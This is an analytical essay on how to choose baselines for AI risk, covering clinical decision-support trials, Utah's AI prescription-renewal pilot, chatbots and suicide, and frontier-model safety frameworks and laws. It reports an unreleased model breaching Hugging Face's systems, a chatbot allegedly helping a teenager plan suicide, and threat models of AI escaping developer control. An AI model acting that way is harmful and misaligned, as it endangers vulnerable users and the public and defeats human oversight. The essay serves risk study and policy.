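In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues did measure what happened to patients. They ran a trial between April and July 2025 at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. They randomly assigned 52 officers to use an AI tool that read their notes during each visit and warned of possible mistakes, and 51 to work without it. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

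Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. But the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 329 of the 353 patients, and at another they saw 90 of 675. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't show whether AI helped a little.

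The study also provides little evidence about rare harms. Thirty-three serious events occurred, including six deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to the AI. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no serious harms from the AI among 4,693 patients is still compatible with a rate of about one in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions. They called the tool safe but warned that finding no difference did not prove it was as safe as working without it.

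Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed only about a fifth of these warnings, and the experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow them were unjustified.

An earlier study in the same clinics, Korom and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), had more favourable results. Across 39,849 visits, officers with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, took part in the study, which mainly measured errors that doctors found in the visit records. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover even if the officer makes a mistake, so illness may fall much less than errors do.

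Both Kenyan studies compared officers who had AI with officers who didn't. That is the right baseline for a clinic deciding whether to buy the tool, but it can't show whether a patient with no clinic nearby would be better off asking a chatbot.

### What the FDA asks of AI devices

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. By mid-2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. The great majority were authorised because they resembled an older device, so their makers usually didn't have to show that patients did better with the device than with a doctor alone.

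IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, had no such predecessor. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor. The trial's targets were to detect at least 85% of patients with the disease and clear at least 82.5% of those without it, and the device achieved 87% and 91%. These targets were absolute, meaning they didn't depend on how well eye doctors do or on how many patients never see one. The device misses about one case in eight, so it is worse than a perfect examination, but many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, and for them it may find disease that nobody would have looked for.

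Many AI tools don't go through FDA review. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the basis for its recommendations themselves. A general chatbot may also fall outside the rules if its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment, even though millions of people use it for those purposes. The amount of evidence the FDA demands therefore depends partly on what a company says its product is for.

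### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. State and federal law normally wouldn't allow this. Utah waived its own rules, and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the developer, Doctronic, as long as the company kept to a contract (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026)).

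The contract covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. It excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine blood tests. The AI may renew a prescription for up to 90 days, but it can't prescribe a new drug or change a treatment plan. In the first of three phases, a doctor has to approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy.

About three months into Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI for prescription refills, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits either. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with those recommendations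 91% of the time. At launch, the company had said that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026).

If the AI had acted alone, about six or seven requests in every 100 would have led to a renewal that the reviewing doctor opposed. This is a rate of disagreement rather than harm, and Doctronic's own analysis found that the disagreements reported in the early months posed at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". But the reviewers were Doctronic's doctors and the sample was small, so the state has begun an independent review. We also can't say whether 91% is good without knowing how often a second doctor disagrees with a renewal that the first doctor approved.

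Critics objected that Doctronic could approve a renewal without seeing the patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that many existing renewals are also approved without it. Doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of requests with little individual review, online clinics renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah's pharmacists can give an emergency refill from pharmacy records alone. It said that requiring the full record would hold the AI to "a standard not currently met by several conventional channels". The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to one of its doctors, but let them decline.

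The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison is weak, because an emergency doctor who lacks the record can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. The record also matters most in long-term illness, because kidney function or blood pressure may have changed since the original prescription. The office relied on the list of excluded drugs to remove the cases where such changes would be most dangerous. It also proposed excluding flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring regular doctor's visits for patients on blood thinners.

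The office also counted the harm of going without care. It cited an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and a survey in which 22% of Utah adults had no primary care provider. Medical Economics (2026) reported that new patients wait an average of about 26 days for an appointment in large American cities. The survey and the wait times support comparing the pilot with no care for some users. The 125,000 deaths don't show how much the pilot could help, since people also stop taking drugs because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness, which faster renewals don't solve.

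Utah's medical board wanted the pilot stopped (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*), and clinicians responsible for licensing said the state had blindsided them (Medical Economics, 2026, *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?*). The pilot is phased, and a doctor still checks every renewal, which addresses part of their concern. The harder decision is whether to remove that check, and the results so far are too limited to justify doing so.

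### Suicide and self-harm among chatbot users

The most widely quoted figures on chatbots and suicide come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users (ABC7 Bay Area, 2025, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*). OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer rate, but it had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026, *An update on our mental health-related work*), so the number would be higher if the rate had stayed the same. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its system flags some other conversations by mistake.

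This count doesn't show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal, or even that its users are more suicidal than other people. In a 2023 government survey, 1.4% of American adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If ChatGPT users made plans at the same rate, and those who did mentioned them to ChatGPT in five or six different weeks of the year, the weekly rate would be about 0.15% even if ChatGPT had caused none of the plans.

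Deaths among users have the same problem. Roughly 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 1,400 of 800 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide in an average week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have talked to it beforehand. But a serious harm could also go unnoticed among so many deaths. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, and national statistics would probably not reveal them.

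Researchers have also tested how chatbots respond to people in danger. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that parents received no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts or self-harm on more than a dozen linked accounts. These tests reveal faults that a company should fix, but they don't measure how often a friend or a search engine would have done better.

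### What a useful comparison would need

To find out whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate, researchers need to compare similar people with and without access. They can't just compare users with non-users, because people may turn to a chatbot when they are already distressed. A sudden change in access would allow a fairer comparison. In November 2025 Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. Researchers could compare its 17-year-old and 18-year-old users before and after the change. Suicides are so rare, though, that researchers would probably have to count hospital visits for self-harm instead. Companies could also randomly assign users to two versions of a safeguard, which would avoid leaving a control group without help.

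Researchers also need to know what the chatbot replaced. Suppose 1.5% of distressed people attempt suicide within a month if they talk to a chatbot, 1% if they talk to a friend or therapist, and 2% if they talk to nobody. The chatbot then reduces the total number of attempts only if more than half its users would otherwise have talked to nobody.

Surveys provide limited evidence about that share. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites a survey of 499 Americans with a continuing mental health condition who had used AI chatbots. About half used them for mental health support, and most of those gave easy access and low cost as reasons. This suggests that many lacked good alternatives, but people who find a chatbot easier to use than a therapist may still have a therapist.

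NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes such a case. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who later died, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Without the chatbot, she might have confided in one of them or told nobody. Her access to a therapist therefore doesn't settle whether to compare ChatGPT with human help or with no help.

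The best evidence comparing a chatbot with no care comes from one built for treatment. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, Michael Heinz and colleagues randomly gave about half of 210 adults four weeks' access to Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by about half on average among users with depression, significantly more than among those on the waiting list. But the researchers excluded actively suicidal people, and staff monitored the conversations. The trial therefore supports supervised use by people with less urgent problems, but doesn't show that an unsupervised general chatbot is safe in a crisis.

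### Lawsuits and limits on AI therapy

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged a weakness relevant to such cases and wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards so that they "remain reliable in long conversations". Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several similar lawsuits.

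To win such a case, the family has to show that a defect or carelessness contributed to one death, not that chatbots raise the suicide rate. A company could therefore be liable even if its chatbot saved more people than it harmed.

Some states have legislated without waiting for the courts. In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork, but can't let it make treatment decisions or talk to clients as a therapist. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. Supporters argued that patients deserve trained people who are accountable to a licensing board, and that a chatbot may agree with a dangerous belief or miss a crisis. New York and California have a narrower rule that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding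 to users who express suicidal thoughts.

Opponents of bans reply that some people can't find or afford a therapist, so a ban leaves them with nothing. Heinz and colleagues' trial gives this reply some support. The Illinois law also probably doesn't cover general chatbots that don't offer therapy, so people who lose access to a product designed with clinicians may turn to one that wasn't designed for therapy at all. But a state that simply allowed AI therapy would have no assurance that the products on sale resembled the one in the trial. Licensing chatbots that had passed such a trial would deal with both problems better than a ban, though small companies might struggle to pay for the trials.

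### Which baseline suits which use

| Use | Baseline | What to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clinician consults AI | Similar clinicians without it | Patients' health, including rare harms |
| AI makes a routine decision, such as a renewal | The usual decision by a clinician, and delay or no treatment for those who would wait | Harm per decision and missed treatment |
| Someone asks a chatbot about symptoms | The mix of doctors, searches, friends and nothing that users would otherwise have chosen | Harm per question and in total |
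| Someone in crisis talks to a chatbot | Similar people without access, plus a minimum standard of conduct | Self-harm, and responses to signs of danger |

The "no care" baseline belongs in every row except the first, but only for users who would otherwise have had no care. A company that applies it to everyone overstates its product's benefit, because some users would have seen a doctor instead. The product can also increase the share of users with no other care, if people stop looking for a therapist once they have a chatbot.

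Comparing a chatbot with no care can help a regulator decide whether to keep it available. But the company should aim higher than that, even for users who had no professional to turn to. Suppose a chatbot prevents 100 suicide attempts a year among people who would otherwise have had no help, and could prevent 50 more if it reliably gave them the number of a crisis line. It is already better than no care, but the company has no good excuse for leaving out the number.

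The law already treats people this way. A doctor at a free clinic must generally still practise competently, even though many of her patients could see no one else, partly because patients rely on her and may stop looking for other help. The same reasoning applies to a company that presents its chatbot as a therapist or lets it make decisions that normally require a licence. Doctronic's terms said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and Utah's AI office wanted that clause removed because the system was in effect exercising clinical judgment.

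American states also have Good Samaritan laws, which protect volunteers who make honest mistakes in an emergency, because fear of being sued might stop them from helping. Companies may argue for similar leniency. Their case is weaker, since they can test their products in advance and often profit from them, but if a court required chatbots to do everything a good therapist can, companies might stop them from discussing suicide at all. A reasonable minimum is to hold chatbots to the parts of professional conduct they can perform, such as noticing signs of danger, refusing to assist self-harm and directing the person to someone who can intervene.

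## How much added risk from frontier AI models is acceptable?

Researchers can compare a chatbot's advice on chest pain with a doctor's, but they have no similar baseline for an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Neither danger replaces an older one with a known annual death toll. Both come mainly from frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time. Developers of these models therefore often argue from marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists.

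### Marginal risk and its baselines

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, define the harm that AI adds by treating each kind of attack separately. The expected harm in a year is the number of attempts, *N*, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, *P*, times the harm done by a success, *h*. The marginal risk is the expected harm with AI (marked 1) minus the expected harm at the baseline (marked 0), summed over all kinds of attack:

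Δ*H* = Σ (*N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀)

Suppose ten groups a year attempt a biological attack, each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of success using a search engine, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 200 deaths a year. If a model raises the chance of success to 4 in 5,000, the expected toll rises to 800, so the model's marginal risk is 600 deaths a year. Even with the model, more than 99% of years would pass without a successful attack, so a few such years after its release would be almost no evidence of whether it had raised the risk.

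Suppose a rival's model had already raised the chance to 3.5 in 5,000, or 700 expected deaths a year. Compared with that model, the new one adds 100 expected deaths a year instead of 600.

Companies and regulators use several baselines:

| Baseline | Where it appears | When it moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search and other tools of a fixed date | OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, which refers to tools available in 2021 | Never |
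| A world without generative AI | Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks | Never |
| The developer's own earlier model | The EU's code of practice, which allows lighter assessment of a model at least as safe as a fully assessed one | When the developer fully assesses a newer model |
| Rivals' models and other tools on offer | Meta's thresholds, and Anthropic's 2025 standard for safeguards | Whenever anyone releases something |

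A fixed baseline gets harder to test against over time. Search engines now give AI-written answers, so researchers who want to know what people could do with 2021 tools have to recreate those tools. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and models.

### The moving baseline

Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 5% to the risk left by the previous one. Ten releases can then raise the total risk by 63%, because 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63. If three rivals take turns, each can point out that the other two made most of the releases. A developer whose new model would raise the risk by 20% can also comply by releasing it in four stages that each add about 4.7%.

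This is the same drift as biocreep, and a fixed baseline prevents it. If the regulator instead capped the total risk at 20% above the original level, the fourth release would exceed the cap by raising the risk to 21.6% above that level.

Under a moving baseline, the risk from each released model helps justify releasing the next. Huber complained about the opposite problem, that regulators held new technologies to stricter standards than old ones. His argument for comparing risks also relied on new technologies replacing more dangerous old ones. A new AI model doesn't make attackers less dangerous in this way, because they will choose whichever model helps them most.

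A company that runs a model on its own computers can remove it from the baseline by withdrawing it or strengthening its safeguards, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Regulators therefore have more reason to be strict about the first open-weight model with a dangerous ability than about the tenth.

A small change of wording can turn a fixed baseline into a moving one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points to Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An earlier version described progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, such as a doubling of the rate. In September 2025 the company replaced those dates with "historical rates". If AI has already sped up research by the time someone calculates the historical rate, a model must speed it up further to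 reach the threshold.

### Risks that no developer counts as its own

Marginal risk can also understate the danger when several companies build similar systems at once. Suppose three companies each have a 10% chance of losing control of a model, and any one loss of control would cause a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. With only two companies it would be 19%, so each company's marginal risk is 8.1 percentage points.

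If the danger comes from a flaw in a method that all three companies use, they may all fail together or not at all. The total risk is then 10% and would stay at 10% without any one of them, so each could truthfully report that it adds no risk. The real situation probably lies between these cases, because the companies' methods are similar but not identical. A regulator who looked only at each company's marginal risk could approve all three without anyone judging whether the total risk was acceptable.

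### When withholding a model prevents little

The best argument for judging models by their marginal risk is that withholding one may prevent nothing if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a company's safeguards would stop 100 attacks a year if attackers had no alternative, but a share *w* of the attackers would get equally good help from a rival. The safeguards then prevent 100(1 − *w*) attacks, or only ten if *w* is 90%. They also block some honest users, such as security staff looking for flaws in their own networks. If *w* is high enough, strict safeguards could do more harm than good.

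This is a sound argument for a company that can't influence its rivals, but it depends on a good estimate of *w*. A rival's model may be expensive, difficult to run or closely monitored, and some attackers will give up. If both companies kept their safeguards, they would prevent all 100 attacks. The defence therefore shows how little one company can achieve alone, but not that the resulting risk is acceptable.

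People can also easily overstate what attackers can already get. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by an exposure factor. This factor is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers, lower if the developer vets its customers, and can be above 1 for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. An open-weight model may therefore add a lot of risk even if it is no more capable than a rival's closed model.

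### What companies may do when rivals are less careful

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, at least 12 companies had published or announced frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for testing and controlling their most capable models. Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, meaning abilities that trigger stronger safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) distinguishes these from risk thresholds, which limit the harm itself. Abilities are easier to test than risk, but a capability threshold doesn't specify how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place.

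Several companies have reserved the right to consider what their rivals do:

| Company | What the policy allowed | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjusting its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the change in risk, announce the adjustment, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, and remain more protective |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Using the small increase in risk relative to competitors to justify a release | No stated method for weighing safety against innovation |
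| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Lowering required safeguards if a rival had passed the same threshold without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Meta, as assessed in 2025 | Treating a threshold as uncrossed unless the model "would uniquely enable" an attack | None needed, because the threshold itself is comparative |

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Its conditions are stricter than the critics' fears might suggest. OpenAI promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", and if that means more protective than the rival's, two companies with the same clause couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other. The safer one could relax until it was only slightly safer than the other, but the other couldn't then use the clause to justify relaxing further.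 The least careful company, which might have no framework at all, would still set the minimum for everyone else.

OpenAI's promise not to "meaningfully increase" overall risk is less reassuring, because no single 5% step in the earlier example would look meaningful.

The clauses also fit poorly with the companies' own thresholds. OpenAI judges a model's help with biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021, so rivals' progress can't change whether the model counts as dangerous. Yet under the clauses, how well OpenAI has to guard that model can depend on its rivals.

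GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise of a unilateral pause and explained its reasons at length. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" and provides for regular risk reports and external review. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Anthropic is supposed to be candid in these reports about a model's absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. This helps guard against the moving baseline, because readers can add up the risk themselves.

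OpenAI is rewriting its framework too. In August 2026 it disclosed preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking, the highest in the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for the release in response. The fixed capability threshold therefore had a practical effect, but OpenAI still decided which safeguards were good enough.

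### Do companies state how much risk they accept?

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI published an assessment of 12 companies' frameworks. They scored each against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best feature of every framework would have scored 54%.

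None of the companies stated a risk tolerance in terms of both probability and severity. Meta scored highest on this part of the assessment, at 22%. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't specify what chance of it would be acceptable. xAI named a much lower level of harm for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and didn't set a tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned AI exploratory and declined to attach acceptance criteria to them.

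A policy that describes 1,000 deaths as severe without giving an acceptable probability allows very different levels of risk. A company could accept a 1 in 100 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, which means ten expected deaths a year, or a 1 in a million yearly chance, which means one expected death every thousand years.

These scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Anterola and colleagues contrast two models from April 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards, whereas Anthropic's had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, a decision that its framework didn't require and that outsiders couldn't have predicted from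 reading it.

Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The field's youth is a fair excuse for not knowing a model's exact risk but a weaker one for not stating a tolerance, because a company can decide how much risk it would accept before it can measure it.

### Berkeley's intolerable-risk thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended how to set these thresholds. They called for "good, not perfect" thresholds, with a margin of safety for errors in estimating risk. They also wanted companies to consult widely and to estimate both the likelihood and severity of each harm.

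Their recommendations are mainly a template for setting limits. They proposed thresholds for some outcomes, but deliberately drew no explicit red lines and gave no definitive probabilities. They covered discrimination, misinformation and economic disruption as well as weapons. This scope includes harms that are already happening, but it makes a single limit impossible because nobody can count biased decisions and deaths in the same unit.

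They still recommended comparing risks, judging whether an increase is "minimal" or "substantial" by reference to "appropriate base cases". Such a threshold changes whenever its base case does. If a company may choose the last model released as the base case, the 5% steps are acceptable again.

### Limits borrowed from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers did put numbers on acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, cite limits that Chauncey Starr recommended for nuclear power. The upper bound was a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 per person, and the design target was 1 in 100 million. (The passage they quote equates the target with 0.1 deaths per million people, but 1 in 100 million is 0.01 per million.)

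Limits on each person's risk work poorly for a technology that could endanger everyone. Applied to 8 billion people, Starr's upper bound would allow 800,000 deaths a year, and his target would allow 80. Suppose an AI system had a 1% chance each year of killing 8 million people. Each person's average risk would be 0.01 × 8 million ÷ 8 billion, or 1 in 100,000 a year. That is a tenth of Starr's upper bound and would just satisfy MEM, the German rail benchmark, but few people would accept that risk.

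Safety engineers therefore also limit societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. Dutch guidance for hazardous industrial sites sets a reference value of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill ten or more people, and 1 in 10 million for those that kill 100 or more. Each tenfold rise in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter. The same formula would give a limit of one in a million billion a year for accidents that kill a million or more. No test could show that an AI model met that limit, just as test flights alone can't show that an aircraft meets aviation's far looser limit on failures. For catastrophes, a regulator has to rely on indirect evidence, such as what the model can do and who can use it.

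### A common threshold for every developer

Anterola and colleagues tried to set a limit using that kind of evidence. For hacking, they proposed that every company should strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated network attack at all within a fixed computing budget. No model had done this until 2026. The test doesn't compare a model with its rivals, so a company can't use earlier releases to justify a new one. Outsiders can also repeat the test.

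The statistical rule has two problems, though. To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, Anterola and colleagues would apply the threshold only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would also have a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, in which case the threshold would not apply. A regulator could fix both problems by requiring more attempts and setting a minimum success rate, but it would have to defend the number chosen.

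They also estimated the real-world harm such a model might cause, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. By their calculation, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To keep the addition below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public. They concluded that keeping the model inside the company was the only option that clearly met that target, though strictly vetted access might also meet it.

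The dollar figures are illustrative. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves and did not count the ways AI helps defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defensive AI is probably most useful. Removing that part would still leave about $18 billion, which is above their $1 billion benchmark. But the benchmark comes from state laws that apply it to a single incident, not to a year's total. It would be extremely strict as a yearly limit, allowing AI to increase cybercrime by only 0.2%.

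Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number for how much added risk from biological weapons is acceptable. An attacker has to get through several stages, from planning to release, and existing tests mostly measure how much AI helps with information in the early stages. Researchers know much less about whether AI helps with the physical work. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues proposed watching for a break in the trend of AI progress instead of estimating harm. Such a break is easier to observe, but the baseline must stay fixed, or fast progress will come to look normal.

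### Have AI companies weakened established safety standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies, and some organisations that campaign for AI safety, of replacing established safety limits with weaker ones. They argue that engineers should measure risk, and that elected representatives and regulators should decide how much to accept. In their account, AI companies have taken over both jobs by appealing to an arms race with China and to "speculative" existential risks. They also object that companies use engineering terms such as "safety case" loosely, and so appear to meet standards that nobody has tested their products against.

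Khlaaf and Myers West are right that AI companies have largely set their own risk limits. Whether the companies have weakened older limits depends on how a model is used. Military systems and power stations already have to meet safety standards, and Khlaaf and Myers West, who were writing mainly about military AI, reasonably argue that putting a language model inside such a system shouldn't relax those standards. But no established limit covered general-purpose models sold to the public, so there was less to weaken.

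They also reject average human performance as a limit, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This argument is persuasive for weapons, where an unfamiliar failure could be disastrous, but less so for driving, where crash records include the harm from both familiar and unfamiliar failures.

The clearest evidence of weakening is in the companies' own documents. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had committed in February 2025 to external testing of its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers certain information. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision added the clause about competitors and stopped naming the internal councils that would review decisions. Neither company clearly justified these changes. Ziosi and colleagues concluded that emerging practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management and may undermine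 it. A company can improve its practices while making its public promises vaguer, but outsiders then have no way to know about the improvement.

### What experts expect

How large is the total risk that these policies are supposed to control? For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts a version of this question in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would have catastrophic results over the next five years, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

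The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments continued their existing practices. For AI with dangerous capabilities, it was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. With practical safety measures, the average estimates still exceeded 10% for five risks and 5% for all 24.

These numbers cover a loss of $100 billion as well as a million deaths, so they don't mean that experts expect a one in five chance of a million deaths. On the estimate that Anterola and colleagues used, AI could cause a $100 billion loss by increasing a single year's cybercrime by a fifth. That loss is far less serious than a million deaths, since it equals only $100,000 per death. The risks also overlap, so we can't add them. As Saeri and colleagues stress, the figures summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies.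 The confidence interval shows how precisely they measured the panel's average opinion, which could itself be wrong.

The experts' estimates are hard to dismiss even after a large discount. If only one in a hundred of the catastrophes from dangerous capabilities killed a million people, the expected toll would be about 430 deaths a year. The experts were judging the combined effect of all AI systems, so a single developer could report a small marginal risk for every release without contradicting them.

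The panel thought users and the general public were most exposed to these risks, while developers and governments were most responsible for reducing them. People who never use a frontier model could die because a company accepted a risk on their behalf. This is a reason to let public authorities set the limit, as Khlaaf and Myers West want, even if the experts' numbers are wrong.

### What the law requires

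No US federal statute limits the catastrophic risk a frontier model may pose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it sets no maximum probability for such an incident. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared standard. A company with a vague framework therefore faces less risk of a fine than one with precise commitments.

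The California law does set one baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI that includes frontier models. A developer can claim this exception by pointing to a textbook or website, but not to a rival's chatbot.

New York's RAISE Act will require developers to have similar frameworks from January 2027 and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Like California, New York lets each developer decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable.

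The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. They must define in advance which risks they will accept, justify the choice, and hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable. These rules are stricter than the American state laws, but the developer still proposes the limit. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and kept its own Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

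OpenAI has proposed that AI companies agree on a series of thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It argued that a company holding back alone loses ground to its rivals, and said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold.

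Developers would have much less excuse to relax safeguards when a rival does if a shared limit bound all of them, including the least careful. A voluntary agreement might not bind that developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently, and had done worst on protecting their models from theft. If a thief copies a model and publishes it, the developer's safeguards no longer protect anyone, and the stolen model becomes part of the baseline against which every rival measures the risk its own models add.
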